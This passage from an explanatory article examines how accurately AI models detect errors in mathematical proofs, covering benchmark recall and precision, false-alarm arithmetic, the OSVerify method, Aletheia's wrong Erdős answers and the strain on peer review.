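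The average model found 53% of the broken proof steps but only 44% of the missing or violated premises, where a proof relies on a condition that the paper has not established. The SNARG error is in the second category.

GPT-6 Astra led, but it also reported about 15 issues per paper, against two to seven for the other models, and the scoring does not penalise extra reports. Over 200 papers that makes roughly 3,000 reports, including 555 known issues. Some of the rest may be real errors that the authors never noticed, some may be duplicates, and some are presumably false. The test does not show how many there are of each, so dividing 555 by 3,000 does not give the model's precision.

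Even this model found every known issue in only 92 of the 200 papers. A clean report is therefore weak evidence that a paper is correct, though it is better evidence that the paper has no serious error. The only Google model in the test, Gemini 3.8 Flash, came last with 21.6%. It ran at a medium reasoning setting and is not a Deep Think model, so its score is a poor guide to how well Google's reviewer performs.

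*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests that also measured precision. The test used 16 AI-written proofs from the second round of FirstProof on which the human referees had agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total, and three were correct. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, with a precision of 76%.

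It found 66%, at almost the same precision, with a method that makes the structure of a proof explicit:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of small modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them.
2. The model checks each module separately. Where a module uses an earlier result, the check covers whether that result's premises hold.
3. Another call decides which of the reported faults matter.

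In one example, an olympiad solution first shows that a set can't contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the non-zero members have the same sign, but the set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies the first statement and not the second. The two are easy to confuse when reading quickly, as are "for nearly every $\gamma$" and "for every $\gamma$" in the SNARG preprint. Once the model has written out what the earlier step established and what the later one needs, the mismatch is visible within a few lines.

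Whole papers are harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had disclosed a total of 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, missed about 40% of these errors even when the results of eight runs were combined. It also reported several other faults per paper that matched no known error.

Other researchers test AI reviewers on planted errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports that the best system caught 27% of the errors in a test on 115 papers, each with one planted error. These systems write general reviews, and the best one ran on a small model, so the result is a poor guide to how well a frontier model would do if it looked only for mistakes in proofs. Planted errors may also be unusually hard to find or odd. *FLAWS* (2025), for instance, has a model discard any planted error that a language model would easily spot, which lowers scores on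 the rest.

Some of the misses in *ProReviewer* were errors that the system had recorded in its working log but left out of the final review. Google's method, which prompts a model to revise its review twice, could lose a correct objection in the same way.

### How a good reviewer can be mostly wrong

If a test contains only flawed papers, a model can score well by flagging nearly everything, even though its flags don't help distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three open models whether ordinary articles from eight journals had "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B reported them in almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B in over 90% of the articles from six of the journals. The answers depended far more on the model than on the journal.

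A second check helps remove false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used one model call to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers and another to remove false reports. Experts then examined 316 of the remaining reports and confirmed 83.2%. But the reports include small slips, which are common in published papers. Fatal errors are much rarer, which is why most of the alarms were false in the invented example of 100 preprints.

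Let $p$ be the share of papers with a fatal error, $r$ the share of those that the reviewer flags, and $f$ the share of sound papers that it flags by mistake. Then the share of flagged papers that really are broken is

$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Nie, Ye and colleagues measured $r$ and $f$ in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026). They limited the share of correct proofs a method could reject, then measured the share of wrong proofs it caught. The table shows the results for a limit of 5%. In their method, OSVerify, one part breaks the proof into pieces and proposes as many errors as it can, and another judges whether each proposed error is imaginary, minor or substantial. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b, a weak model chosen deliberately to simulate the review of problems at the edge of a reviewer's ability.

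| Method | Putnam competition proofs | Hard2Verify competition proofs | FirstProof research proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judgement could keep within the 5% limit only by accepting everything.

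If the best FirstProof result held for 1,000 papers, 50 of which had a fatal error, the reviewer would catch about 31 of the 50. It would also flag 5% of the 950 sound papers, or about 48, so only 31 of its 79 flags, or 39%, would be correct. If half of the 1,000 papers had a fatal error, 93% of its flags would be correct. To reach 90% in the first case, it could wrongly flag only about one sound paper in 275.

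The same reasoning applies to the 76% precision that Barkallah and colleagues measured. Thirteen of their 16 proofs were flawed, so precision would likely be lower on a set of mostly sound papers. The example is rough because it applies rates for individual proofs to whole papers, and because Nie and colleagues chose their cut-offs already knowing the right answers. A stronger model would presumably have better rates, but unless its false alarm rate is very low, experts still have to check the errors it reports.

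Nie and colleagues found that checking an objection is easier than finding one. They measured how reliably the same model told bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole FirstProof solutions and 0.90 when it judged one proposed error at a time. This supports the self-criticism in Google's prompt.

### Aletheia's wrong answers

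Google has published enough data to calculate an error rate for Aletheia on a different task, a run on 700 open Erdős problems. Experts could grade 200 of its answers and found 137 wrong. The other 63 were mathematically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question asked.

A Gemini-based reviewer would not necessarily be wrong about two times in three, because reviewing a proof is a different task from solving an open problem. Solving one requires a complete chain of correct steps, and nobody knows beforehand whether a reachable one exists. A reviewer has a finished argument to read and needs to find only one broken step. A model that fails on nearly every open problem could still detect a mismatch between a definition and a construction.

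A model can also be better at writing proofs than at grading them. Barkallah and colleagues point out that Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but was only 50% accurate when it graded other solutions to olympiad problems.

The Erdős run offers some evidence about checking, because Aletheia's own Verifier had approved all 137 wrong answers. But calculating the Verifier's recall would also require the number of wrong attempts it rejected. When nearly all attempts at a problem are wrong, even a strict check can let through more wrong answers than right ones.

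For this situation Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many answers an expert has to read to find one valid answer:

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that are valid, TNR is the share of invalid answers that the filter rejects, and FNR is the share of valid answers that it rejects. With 13 useful answers in 200 and no filter, an expert reads about 15 answers for each useful one. A filter as good as the best FirstProof result would cut that to about seven. This estimate is probably optimistic for Aletheia's output, since these wrong answers had already passed one automatic check.

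### Twelve clean reviews

Repeating an AI review may help less than one would hope. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with models from Anthropic and OpenAI found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found one that affected three places, even though it ran on an older OpenAI model than one used in the earlier checks. If each round had independently had a 50% chance of catching the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. So either each round had a poor chance of catching it, or the models tended to miss the same errors.

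Liu co-wrote both the proof and the paper on OSVerify, and picked the case to show what the tool can do. The case is good evidence that a dozen reviews can all miss an error, but it does little to show that OSVerify is usually right.

The same tool also read 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics and found a mistake in each that OpenAI's internal review had missed. According to Liu, experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. That is the more usual outcome when someone finds an error in a proof, whereas the SNARG gap invalidated the main theorem.

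### Gaps, attacks and bugs

None of these rates is specific to cryptography, and they apply only to gaps in written proofs. AI tools can also find attacks on a cryptographic design or bugs in the code that implements it, but a good record at one of these tasks doesn't establish a good record at the others. Attacks and bugs are often easier to confirm than gaps in proofs. Anyone with the means can run an attack to see whether it works, and others can usually reproduce the crash or wrong output that a bug causes. To confirm a gap in a proof, specialists have to read the argument. Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices is closest to an attack, though nobody can run it yet, and zkSecurity mostly looks for bugs in its code audits.

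### Checking as the bottleneck

Woodruff and colleagues title one of their closing sections "The Shifting Bottleneck: An Impending Crisis in Peer Review". Jayaram and colleagues, who include Woodruff, develop the argument at length. They say that models are speeding up the production of papers, while a careful reader may still need days to check one dense proof. Submissions to the three largest machine-learning conferences rose from 17,051 in 2020 to 45,354 in 2025, and they estimate nearly 74,000 for 2026. They propose using AI to check papers as well. Google builds a tool for this and so has an interest in the proposal, but the growth in submissions is real.

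Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

AI review relieves this bottleneck only if its objections take less work to check than the papers do. Jayaram and colleagues concede that reviewers who use AI may end up verifying the AI's review instead of the paper. They also warn that when authors use such tools first, the obvious faults disappear and weak papers become harder to recognise. Human review is also inconsistent. In 2021 the conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23% of them. Accepting papers at random would have produced disagreement on about 35%. The committees were judging merit, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers catch a broken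 proof.

Some conferences have so far used AI reviews only to help authors. The STOC trial did not show its reviews to the programme committee, and ICML showed them only to the authors. By the time of Google's developer conference in 2026, the tool had processed over 10,000 papers across STOC, ICML and NeurIPS, according to Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery*. Only help before posting could have prevented the public retraction of a preprint like Guan and Yogev's.

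The AI conference AAAI went further for its 2026 meeting and generated a clearly labelled AI review for every submission to its main track. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, did not allow fully AI-generated reviews in 2026, but Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis that classed 21% of its reviews that year as fully AI-generated. The analysis was by Pangram Labs, which develops software for detecting AI-written text.
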